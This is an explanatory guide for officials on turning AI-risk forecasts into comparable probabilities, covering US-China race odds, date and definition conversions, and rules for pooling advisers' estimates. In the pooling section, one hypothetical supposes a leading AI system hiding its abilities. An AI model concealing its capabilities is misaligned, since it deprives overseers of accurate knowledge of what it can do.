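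True forecasts attach a probability to an event that somebody can later check. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which works with the US government, asks forecasters which countries will take the lead in AI research, microelectronics, software and skilled workers. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its panel about security and geopolitics. But there seems to be no good published forecast of rival victory in the sense of lasting domination, so an official who wants one will have to ask for it. A usable question might be:

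> Suppose that from June 1, 2027 the United States stops its developers from training more powerful AI systems for one year, and China makes no promise to do the same. What is the probability that, before January 1, 2047, AI gives the government of China power over the rest of the world that no group of countries could take away within the following 20 years? Count only futures in which humans still control AI.

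An official in Beijing can swap the two countries. The last sentence keeps this outcome separate from extinction and disempowerment.

Nobody could score the answers before the 2040s. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has a method that could help. In its Foretell project, it split vague scenarios about US-China tensions and the AI industry into near-term predictors, found measures for each and asked a crowd to forecast those measures. For rival victory, the measures might include China's output of advanced chips and how many months its best model trails the best US model. Forecasting these badly is a reason to give someone less weight, though forecasting them well doesn't prove that the person can judge domination.

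### From a lead to a probability

The official can also make a rough estimate of who will build transformative AI first. Let $L$ be the lead, which is how many months earlier the official's own country should get there, on average. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two arrival dates, a measure of how far that difference could be from $L$. The rival is first if the difference turns out to be less than zero, and zero is $L/\sigma$ standard deviations below the average. If the difference follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

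$$P(\text{rival first})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $x$. With a lead of 7 months and a standard deviation of 12 months, $L/\sigma$ is 0.58 and the rival's chance of being first is 28%.

People can easily get $\sigma$ badly wrong. Suppose an adviser expects the United States to build transformative AI in 2035 and China to build it in 2036, with a standard deviation of five years for each date. If the two dates were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}=7.1$ years, and China's chance of being first would be $\Phi(-1/7.1)$, or 44%.

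But the dates aren't independent. Most of the five years comes from not knowing how hard transformative AI is to build, and if it takes until 2045 in California, it will probably take until about then in Hangzhou too. This shared uncertainty moves both dates together and cancels out of the difference. The full formula includes the correlation $\rho$ between the dates:

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_{\text{own}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rival}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{own}}\,\sigma_{\text{rival}}$$

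With a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 7.1 years to 1 year, and China's chance of winning falls from 44% to 16%.

The error gets worse as the shared uncertainty grows. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, this expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If the distribution is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 19 years. Treating the two countries' dates as independent would then give a rival that is 7 months behind a 49% chance of winning, and even one that is 3 years behind a 46% chance. An official who keeps getting answers just below 50% should suspect this mistake and ask advisers directly how much the gap between the countries could change.

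### How long the lead is and how much it could change

The 7 months in the first example is Epoch AI's average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months in that time. Later reports differ on whether it is narrowing or widening. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. On November 27, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of somebody else's).

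The newest estimate of the lead over China is nine months, the upper end of a projection. With a standard deviation of 12 months, that lead gives China a 23% chance of being first. Gaps reported as percentages are less useful, because the formula needs a lead in time. They may also come from different tests, so the difference between the Stanford index's 2.7% in April and Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% in June doesn't mean that the gap doubled.

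Even on a single index, converting points to months takes care, because the same gap in points is a shorter lag when the frontier is rising faster. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) have trailed the frontier by 8 points on average, which Epoch AI measured as a lag of four months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points would be a lag of about seven months.

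The best Chinese lab is also not always the same one. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China. Suppose all labs were equally good on average, and luck moved each one's arrival date independently with a standard deviation of six months. The earliest of ten Chinese labs would then arrive about nine months before the average, and the earliest of three American labs about five months before it, so China would gain about four months from having more labs. An official who considers only America's lead over DeepSeek will therefore overestimate its lead over China.

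The standard deviation depends on how long the race lasts. If the lead drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 4 months after one year, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of years. A lead of 9 months today then gives these results:

| Transformative AI arrives in | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the rival is first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 6% |
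| 9 years | 12 months | 23% |
| 24 years | 19.6 months | 32% |

The first row roughly matches the date in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which expects transformative AI by 2028, and the last row matches the panel's median of 2050. So, other things equal, an American who thinks transformative AI is very close should be *less* worried that China will build it first.

Random drift is a crude assumption. A stolen model could erase the lead in a day. But Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by distilling American models and getting around export controls. Copying can keep a lab within a few months of the leader for years, but it is a poor way to overtake. If copying is the main reason the gap has stayed small, a bell curve in which the lead is as likely to shrink, even below zero, as to grow will overstate China's chance of winning.

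### How the rival responds

Each of these estimates needs to specify what the United States does, because China may respond to it. If the United States stops for a year, China may carry on as before, speed up to use the opportunity, or slow down because it has less to copy. If the United States speeds up, China may do so too. The table below applies the formula to a lead of 9 months and a standard deviation of 12 months, using invented Chinese responses.

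| What the United States does | What China does | New lead | Chance that China is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | Continues as before | 9 months | 23% |
| Gains 6 months by racing | Continues as before | 15 months | 11% |
| Gains 6 months by racing | Also gains 6 months | 9 months | 23% |
| Loses 12 months by pausing | Loses 6 months, with less to copy | 3 months | 40% |
| Loses 12 months by pausing | Continues as before | −3 months | 60% |
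| Loses 12 months by pausing | Gains 3 months | −6 months | 69% |

The size of China's response matters about as much as the action it responds to. A pause could leave China's chance of being first at 40% or raise it to 69%, and racing could halve that 40% or leave it unchanged while bringing transformative AI closer. An adviser who gives one number for "if we pause" has assumed a response, perhaps without noticing, so the official should ask what response the number assumes.

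There is little evidence about how either government would respond. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries continuing to race while expressing concern about the risks. In the CFR survey, 53% of respondents thought that a US-China conflict would concentrate frontier AI among fewer actors. Brandt and Segal suggest this is because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely. This is some reason to expect that hostile moves would speed up the rival's AI development.

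An official in Beijing can use the same formula with a negative lead. If China is 9 months behind, the United States has a 77% chance of being first. If China paused for a year and the United States carried on, this would rise to 96%. The rival's chance would therefore rise by 19 percentage points, compared with 37 if the United States paused and China carried on. Pausing reduces a country's chance of being first by less if it is already behind.

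### Whether being first would last

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls, stopped most distillation and sped up the use of AI, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open, and China's models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground by adopting AI faster and by selling cheap models and data centers abroad.

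Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario. Even in the bad one, China doesn't have the best model or achieve lasting domination, so an official can't enter that scenario's probability in the table as the probability that a rival wins. Both scenarios are ways of competing, and the United States doesn't decide to slow its own developers in either, so comparing them can't help much with a choice between racing, holding back and seeking an agreement.

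The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. Stricter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, some of which it accuses of copying American models, and it asks the US government to promote exports of American AI, which would help its own sales. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at CFR, also thinks that export controls helped create the American lead, which he puts at seven months. But an official should check the case for a 12-to-24-month lead with people who don't sell AI.

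In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, McGuire, Duffy and colleagues each give their views. McGuire thinks that AI may be entering a "takeoff", in which its abilities grow very fast. His colleagues are less sure that there is a race to win. Jessica Brandt writes that the competition over AI is continuous and has many parts, "more akin to a decathlon than a sprint", whereas a race is a single winner-take-all event in which the margin of victory doesn't matter. Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity, thinks superintelligence unlikely and expects the important contest to be over adoption.

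Anthropic partly agrees with the sceptics. It says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But it argues that a lead grows, because better AI helps to build its successor, and that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. The main question is whether the country that is ahead when AI starts improving itself can gain a permanent lead, or whether the other will catch up as it has so far.

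The official can make advisers state their view on this by splitting rival victory into two routes:

$$P(\text{victory})=P(\text{first})\,P(\text{victory}\mid\text{first})+P(\text{not first})\,P(\text{victory}\mid\text{not first})$$

Suppose two American advisers both accept the 23% chance that China is first. One thinks that a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, and gives China a 50% chance of lasting domination if it is first and 2% if it isn't. The other thinks AI is more like electricity, and gives 5% and 3% for the same two cases. Their probabilities of rival victory are therefore 13% and 3%. If the United States paused for a year and China carried on, both advisers would put China's chance of being first at 60%. The first adviser's probability of rival victory would rise to 31%, and the second's only to 4%.

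## Making different people's estimates comparable

An official who writes the questions can make every answer refer to the same outcome, date and action. But most available estimates come from interviews, posts and surveys that nobody coordinated. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a 10% probability to the death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming very fast AI progress. That September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a probability of more than 10% to the death of all humans within a decade. To compare the two, the official has to adjust for the different dates, conditions and definitions of catastrophe, and each adjustment needs an assumption that the forecaster may not share.

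### Dates

The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. If someone gives a probability $p$ for the next $t$ years, the chance of getting through those years safely is $1-p$, and the probability of a catastrophe within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{T/t}$$

If the risk stays at 10% per decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 is $0.9^{7.4}$, or 46%, so the risk by 2100 is 54%. Conversely, at a constant rate, a 25% risk by 2100 is equivalent to a risk of $1-0.75^{10/74}$, or about 4%, over ten years.

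A constant yearly risk makes sense for asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. With AI, most of the danger may come in the few years around the arrival of very capable systems, when nobody has any experience of controlling them. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, for example, has no deadline. If we treat it as the risk by 2100 and assume a constant yearly risk, we get a 4% risk over the next ten years, with most of the danger after 2036. That is hard to reconcile with his company's expectation that transformative AI will arrive by 2028.

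The opposite assumption is that all of the danger comes when AGI arrives, and that AGI is equally dangerous whenever that is. If $A_t$ is the person's probability that AGI arrives within $t$ years, then

$$p_T=p_t\times\frac{A_T}{A_t}$$

Suppose someone is 80% sure AGI will arrive within ten years and certain it will by 2100. Their 10% estimate for the next ten years becomes 12.5% by 2100. If someone else gives AGI a 20% chance within ten years and an 80% chance by 2100, their 10% becomes 40%. The median answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is closer to the second person's view. An official who wants to convert an estimate to a different date should therefore ask when the person expects AGI.

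The institute's forecasts can test both assumptions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel as 339 experts who make forecasts every month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, or Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The experts estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for three dates, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

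The table compares their median answers with the probabilities that the 2030 answer alone would imply if the yearly risk were constant. Each period runs from mid-2026 to the end of the year listed.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, experts' median | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, constant yearly risk | 1% | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| Slow progress, experts' median | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
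| Slow progress, constant yearly risk | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

With rapid progress, assuming a constant yearly risk matches the experts' estimates well up to 2050. After that it gives figures that are too high, because the experts' yearly risk halves. With slow progress, it gives less than half of the experts' figure for 2050. That fits the idea that the danger arrives with the technology, which comes later when progress is slow.

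But the experts don't seem to expect a short period of danger either. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or beat the best humans by 2030, yet half of the 10% risk falls after 2050. So neither formula describes this panel's answers well. The test is also rough, because the median answers for 2030 and 2100 may come from different people, and people often choose round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10% without thinking about the risk in each year.

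Without an assumption about timing, an official can say only that the probability can't be lower with a later deadline. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a probability above 10% by 2100, but no specific figure. An estimate with no deadline, like Amodei's, is an upper limit on the probability by any date.

The constant-risk formula does not work for the probability that a rival is first to build transformative AI. Only one country can be first, so the yearly chance drops to zero once someone has built it.

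### Conditions

The panel's 2% and 10% by 2100 each assume a particular speed of progress, and Hubinger's estimate doesn't. The formula that gave Ana's and Ben's p(doom), called the law of total probability, also works with scenarios $s$ in place of actions:

$$P(C)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(C\mid s)$$

The sum for the panel has to include three scenarios, because the institute also defines a moderate one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes all three. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced human a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

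The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no risk for the moderate scenario and no probability for any of the three scenarios. Averaging the 2% risk under slow progress and the 10% risk under rapid progress to get 6% would mean assuming that the two are equally likely and that nothing in between can happen. If the risk under moderate progress is also between 2% and 10%, then so is the overall risk, but the two published numbers aren't enough to narrow that range.

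Karger and colleagues asked people directly for their probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that study reports that economists gave 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress on average, which leaves 39% for slow. With $m$ for the missing risk under moderate progress, the total is

$$0.39\times2\%+0.47\times m+0.14\times10\%=2.2\%+0.47m$$

This comes to 3.1% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 6.9% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. If we assume $m$ is 5%, the result is 4.5%.

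These weights come from economists, not from the panel that supplied the risks. Superforecasters gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 55%, and AI experts gave them 62%, so using a different group's forecasts would change the weights somewhat. The weights are also getting old, since the survey ended in February 2026 and AI has progressed quickly since.

Combining medians can also give an answer that differs from the typical expert's. Suppose three experts see no danger unless progress is rapid. They put the probability of rapid progress at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the risk of catastrophe if it happens at 10%, 50% and 1%, respectively. Their overall risk estimates are therefore 1%, 25% and 0.9%, with a median of 1%. Multiplying the median probability of rapid progress (50%) by the median risk if it happens (10%) gives 5%. Anyone who has the individual answers should calculate each person's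 overall risk before taking the median.

The single number is useful for comparing forecasters. To compare actions, the official needs new weights for each action $a$:

$$P(C\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(C\mid s,a)$$

Suppose racing would change the weights to 25% slow, 45% moderate and 30% rapid. If the risk within each scenario stays the same, again assuming 5% for moderate progress, the probability of catastrophe rises from 4.5% to 5.8%. This calculation assumes that racing is dangerous only because it speeds up AI. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which partly supports that assumption. But a government that races might also skip safety tests, which would raise the risk within each scenario.

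### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's answers are forecasts of vote shares, so they can't be read as probabilities of the scenarios, though they seem to offer better weights than the economists' answers do. In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute presented the same kind of scenarios and asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for the state of AI. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. A scenario's expected vote share can be very different from its chance of getting the most votes. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

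The institute first reported the answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected in November 2025, and by early December the institute had changed the wording. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The institute had a reason for asking in this way. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the institute will be able to score the forecasts. The price is that the vote share can't be turned back into a probability without knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to vote. Let $h$ be the share that would choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and $f$ the share that would choose it anyway if progress isn't. A forecaster whose probability of rapid progress is $p$ should expect an average share of

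$$s=p\,h+(1-p)\,f \quad\text{so that}\quad p=\frac{s-f}{h-f}$$

If the panel always votes correctly, an expected share of 23% voting "rapid" means a probability of 23%. If 80% of the panel would vote "rapid" when it is true and 10% when it is false, the probability is 19%. If those figures are 90% and 20%, the probability is 4%. At least one forecaster later admitted to misreading the question and giving a probability instead of a share, and there is no way to tell how many others did the same.

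Treating the vote shares (28% slow, 49% moderate, 23% rapid) as probabilities raises the total risk only slightly, from 4.5% on the economists' weights to 5.3%. The missing risk under moderate progress can change the total by much more. The mistake matters far more when estimating how likely rapid progress is, because it is the difference between 4% and 23%.

### Definitions

Definitions are the hardest to convert, because the outcomes overlap without being versions of one another.

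| Outcome | An event that counts | An event that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A virus designed with AI kills everybody | The virus kills 99% of people and the rest rebuild |
| Disempowerment | AI systems take control for good and keep humans comfortable | A war kills billions, but humans stay in control |
| Over 10% of people dead within five years | An AI-designed virus kills a billion people | AI systems take control without killing anyone |
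| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study described below | A cyberattack costs $150 billion and kills nobody | A cyberattack costs $50 billion and kills nobody |

If everybody dies within five years, then more than 10% of people do, so a person's probability of sudden extinction can't be higher than their probability for the panel's outcome. But their p(doom), which covers existential catastrophe as a whole, could be higher or lower than their probability for the panel's outcome, because disempowerment needn't kill anyone and humanity could recover from losing a billion people.

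Even the term "existential catastrophe" has different definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI put the probability of one by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years. An AI takeover that kept the economy running and left humans alive but powerless would not count. The worried group's p(doom) in the sense used here may therefore be well above 20%.

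People also disagree about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. In Wave 9, the experts' median probability that a catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, given rapid progress, was 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. Some forecasters attributed most of the risk to AI because they expected it to be involved in almost every possible disaster. Others treated the main dangers from other sources as separate. Two people who expect the same nuclear war, with AI advising the generals, could disagree about whether to count it as caused by AI.

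The most tempting numbers to misuse come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts for MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might do by 2030, the highest being "catastrophic". Assuming that organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities".

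None of these figures is a p(doom), because "catastrophic" could mean, for example, more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide), more than $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic even with sensible precautions, and presumably few of them were thinking of human extinction.

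The 18 figures can't be combined into an overall probability either. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1-0.9^{18}$, or 85%. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could come under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks", and a race between developers, which has its own category, could contribute to both.

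Extending the forecast to a later date makes it even more misleading to use as a p(doom). If the yearly risk is constant, a 21.5% chance within five years becomes 97% by 2100. That is not an absurd probability that AI will at some point do over $100 billion of damage, or something comparably bad, but it would be near the top of the range of p(doom) estimates.

The study compares two policies, which most surveys don't. With "pragmatic" measures against AI risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. A p(doom) might not fall by the same proportion, because measures that prevent an expensive cyberattack may do little against an AI system that is trying to take power. Saeri and colleagues also described the measures only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

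No fixed factor converts estimates for one definition of catastrophe into estimates for another. The best substitute is the ratio between two answers from the same people in the same survey, because the forecasters stay the same when the definition changes. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median chance of over 10% of people dying by then was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. By these medians, the milder event was between 12 and 62 times as likely.

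The ratio between the chance of catastrophe and the chance of extinction can change greatly with the date. In the institute's earlier tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of killing over 10% of people by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by then, a ratio of 100, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. For 2100 their figures were 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of less than 6, and the tournament's specialists gave 12% and 3%, a ratio of 4. Perhaps the forecasters thought that AI in the 2020s could help start a pandemic but would be too weak to kill the survivors. An official should therefore convert an estimate to the new date first and then apply the ratio for that date.

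### Three estimates converted

The table below converts three estimates into the unconditional probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The third estimate is the median answer to the 2023 AI Impacts survey question with a 100-year deadline. An asterisk marks every cell that rests on an assumption.

| | Hubinger | Expert panel, Wave 9 | AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | More than 10% | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 5% |
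| Original outcome | All humans die | Over 10% of people die | Extinction or disempowerment |
| Original deadline | Within ten years | 2100 | Within 100 years |
| After converting the date | More than 54%* | No change | 3.9%* |
| After removing the condition | No change | 4.5%* | No change |
| After converting the definition | No change | 0.8% to 1.1%* | 1.9%* |
| Limit without a point estimate | More than 10% | At most 10%* | At most 5% |

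Both date conversions assume a constant yearly risk. Removing the condition from the panel's estimate requires the economists' weights and a 5% risk under moderate progress. Converting the panel's definition requires the tournament's ratios of 4 and 5.6. The panel's upper limit has an asterisk because it still assumes that moderate progress is no more dangerous than rapid progress. The AI Impacts survey's 1.9% assumes that half of the probability is for extinction. If only a quarter were, the result would be about 1%.

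The 54% is the least reliable number in the table. If Hubinger thinks nearly all of the danger will come in the next decade, the figure for 2100 could be barely above 10%. An official could settle this better by asking him than by using any formula. Even at 10%, Hubinger's estimate would be about ten times the panel's, so the two disagree widely about extinction even though their original numbers were almost the same.

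## Choosing a rule for combining the estimates

A government that consults several people should expect their estimates to differ as much as Hubinger's and the expert panel's, but it still needs one probability for each outcome under each action. A *pooling rule* is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Two pooling rules applied to the same five answers can give results that differ by a factor of thirty.

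### Four rules applied to the same five answers

Suppose five advisers estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe if the government races. Their estimates are 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 95%.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and here it is 5%. With an even number of answers, it is halfway between the middle two.

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

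$$p_{\text{lin}}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. They can differ if the official trusts some advisers more than others, but here each adviser gets a weight of one fifth, which makes the linear pool 24.4%.

The *logarithmic pool* is the weighted geometric mean of the odds, turned back into a probability:

$$o_{\text{log}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}\qquad p_{\text{log}}=\frac{o_{\text{log}}}{1+o_{\text{log}}}$$

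The five advisers' odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 49, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 19 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.087, or a probability of 8.0%. The advisers who said 5% and 95% cancel each other out because their odds multiply to 1. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the *log-odds*) and converting back gives the same result, which is how the method got its name.

*Extremizing* moves a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

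$$o_{\text{ext}}=o_{\text{log}}^{\,a}$$

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by $a$. Doubling the log-odds turns 8.0% into 0.8%. The usual justification is that each forecaster lacks some of the others' information and therefore stays too close to 50%.

The table shows how each rule responds when one answer changes.

| | All five answers | Without the 95% | Without the 0.1% | 0.1% becomes 1 in 30 million | 0.1% becomes zero |
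|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Linear pool | 24.4% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.0% | 2.2% | 21.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds doubled | 0.8% | 0.05% | 6.7% | 0.01% | 0% |

The adviser who said 95% accounts for 19 of the linear pool's 24.4 percentage points. Removing that answer cuts both the linear pool and the logarithmic pool by more than two-thirds. Changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 1 in 30 million barely changes the linear pool, but it cuts the logarithmic pool from 8.0% to 1.1%.

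That change could easily happen by accident, because the college graduates' median was 2% in percentages but 1 in 30 million in the "1 in X" format. An official should therefore worry much more about the question's format when using the logarithmic pool than when using the linear pool.

A single answer of 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero, unless another adviser says 100%, in which case the pool is undefined because the formula multiplies zero by infinity. A common fix is to replace 0% with 1%, but here that can move the pool in the wrong direction. If the most optimistic adviser lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0%, the replacement raises the pool from 8.0% to 12.2%. It is better to ask the adviser whether a catastrophe is really impossible. If the adviser insists that it is, the official can use the median or the linear pool.

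### What each rule guarantees

Mathematicians compare pooling rules by listing properties a good rule might have, called axioms, and working out which rules have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main results.

The linear pool calculates each event's probability only from the advisers' probabilities for that event, so nobody can shift its probability of extinction by adding a question about disempowerment to the survey. If all the advisers agree on every probability, it returns those probabilities. Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980, and McConway in 1981, that the linear pool is the only rule with both properties when there are at least three possible outcomes.

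With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the advisers' probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results up so they add to 100%. This can produce a probability that no adviser holds.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Second adviser | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

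Both advisers put the total probability of a catastrophe at 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives 6.2%. It would have given 10% if the official had asked only whether there would be a catastrophe, without separating the two kinds. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example of the same effect in *Opinion Pooling* (2024). Two forecasters each give a 50% chance of a dry day, but their pooled chance of a dry day becomes 52% once they distinguish heavy rain from light rain.

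This can lead a government to reject unanimous advice. Suppose an agreement would eliminate the danger, and both advisers consider its drawbacks as bad as an 8% chance of catastrophe. Each thinks the agreement is worth it, because it removes a 10% chance of catastrophe. An official who relies on the logarithmic pool's 6.2% would turn it down. If the advisers agree about how bad each outcome is, the linear pool can't cause this problem, because the expected value it gives an action is the average of the advisers' own expected values.

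With more than two outcomes, the median has a different problem, because the medians for each outcome may not add up to 100%. Suppose three advisers split their probability among extinction, disempowerment and neither. One gives 10%, 1% and 89%, another gives 1%, 10% and 89%, and the third gives 1%, 1% and 98%. The medians are 1%, 1% and 89%, which add up to 91%.

The main advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose one adviser gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. Researchers then discover that a leading AI system has been hiding its abilities, and both advisers think this discovery is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each adviser multiplies their odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to about 9% and 71%. The official gets the same result by pooling these new probabilities as by pooling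 the old ones and multiplying the pooled odds by ten.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 54% | 40% |
| Logarithmic pool | 33% | 33% |

This property is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List point out that without it, someone who controls information can influence the result by choosing when to release it. An AI company that wanted a low linear pool would publish the discovery before the advisers gave their answers, rather than after the official had pooled them.

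But the order may matter for a good reason. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert people at a horse race, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks Sugar probably lost. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record and arguably deserves more weight in a forecast of today's race, but the logarithmic pool leaves the weights unchanged.

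Updating the linear pool shifts the weights in this way. Suppose the discovery about the AI system had a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The worried adviser would have given the discovery a 14% chance in advance, and the other adviser about 5%. The official would get the 54% in the table by updating both advisers' estimates and then giving 72% of the weight to the worried adviser, who was less surprised by the discovery.

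When there are three or more outcomes, a rule that treats each event separately, keeps unanimous answers and gives the same result before and after an update must copy one person's probabilities and ignore everyone else's. The logarithmic pool has all three properties for a single yes-or-no question, but a government's decision table has several outcomes, such as extinction, disempowerment and rival victory. Genest and Zidek compared the linear and logarithmic pools in a 1986 review, and Dietrich and List conclude that no single approach suits every case.

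Both pools can also make events dependent when every adviser considers them independent. Suppose one adviser gives each of two steps towards a catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and both think the steps are independent. Their probabilities that both steps happen are 1% and 25%, which the linear pool averages to 13%. Pooling each step separately gives 30% for each, and multiplying these gives only 9%. An official should therefore multiply each adviser's step probabilities together before pooling.

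### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List argue that when all the advisers say 5%, the pool should be 5% only if they base their answers on the same information. If each has different evidence, the group knows more than any of its members, so its probability should move further from the prior than theirs did.

For this case they recommend multiplying the evidence instead of averaging the answers. If everyone started from the same odds $o_0$ and then learned something that nobody else knew, the pooled odds are

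$$o=o_0\prod_i\frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

where $o_i$ is each adviser's odds now. Suppose three advisers all started at 1%, and each moved to 5% because of separate, independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.2. All three together multiply them by 141, which brings the probability to 59%.

Extremizing the same three answers by doubling the log-odds gives 0.3%. Both methods are meant to account for information that the advisers don't share, but they move the estimate in opposite directions, because ordinary extremizing assumes that everyone started at 50% and moved down. Many people probably start out thinking that human extinction is very unlikely and raise their estimate when they hear the arguments about AI. Extremizing their answers towards zero would exaggerate their starting assumption and discount what they have learned since.

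The 59% is more trustworthy only if the evidence is separate. Most of the arguments about AI catastrophe are public, and three advisers who have all read Carlsmith's report are relying on the same evidence. Employees of AI companies know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, but colleagues at the same company mostly know the same things.

The right combined probability can depend on what each person knows, as a card game shows. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards and privately report a 50% chance that the third player will win. All four pooling rules give 50%. But a player with the king would have reported 0%, so neither of them has it, and the third player is certain to win. No formula that takes only the numbers as input can get this right. An official should therefore ask advisers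 for their reasons as well as their probabilities.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can also test pooling rules on past forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

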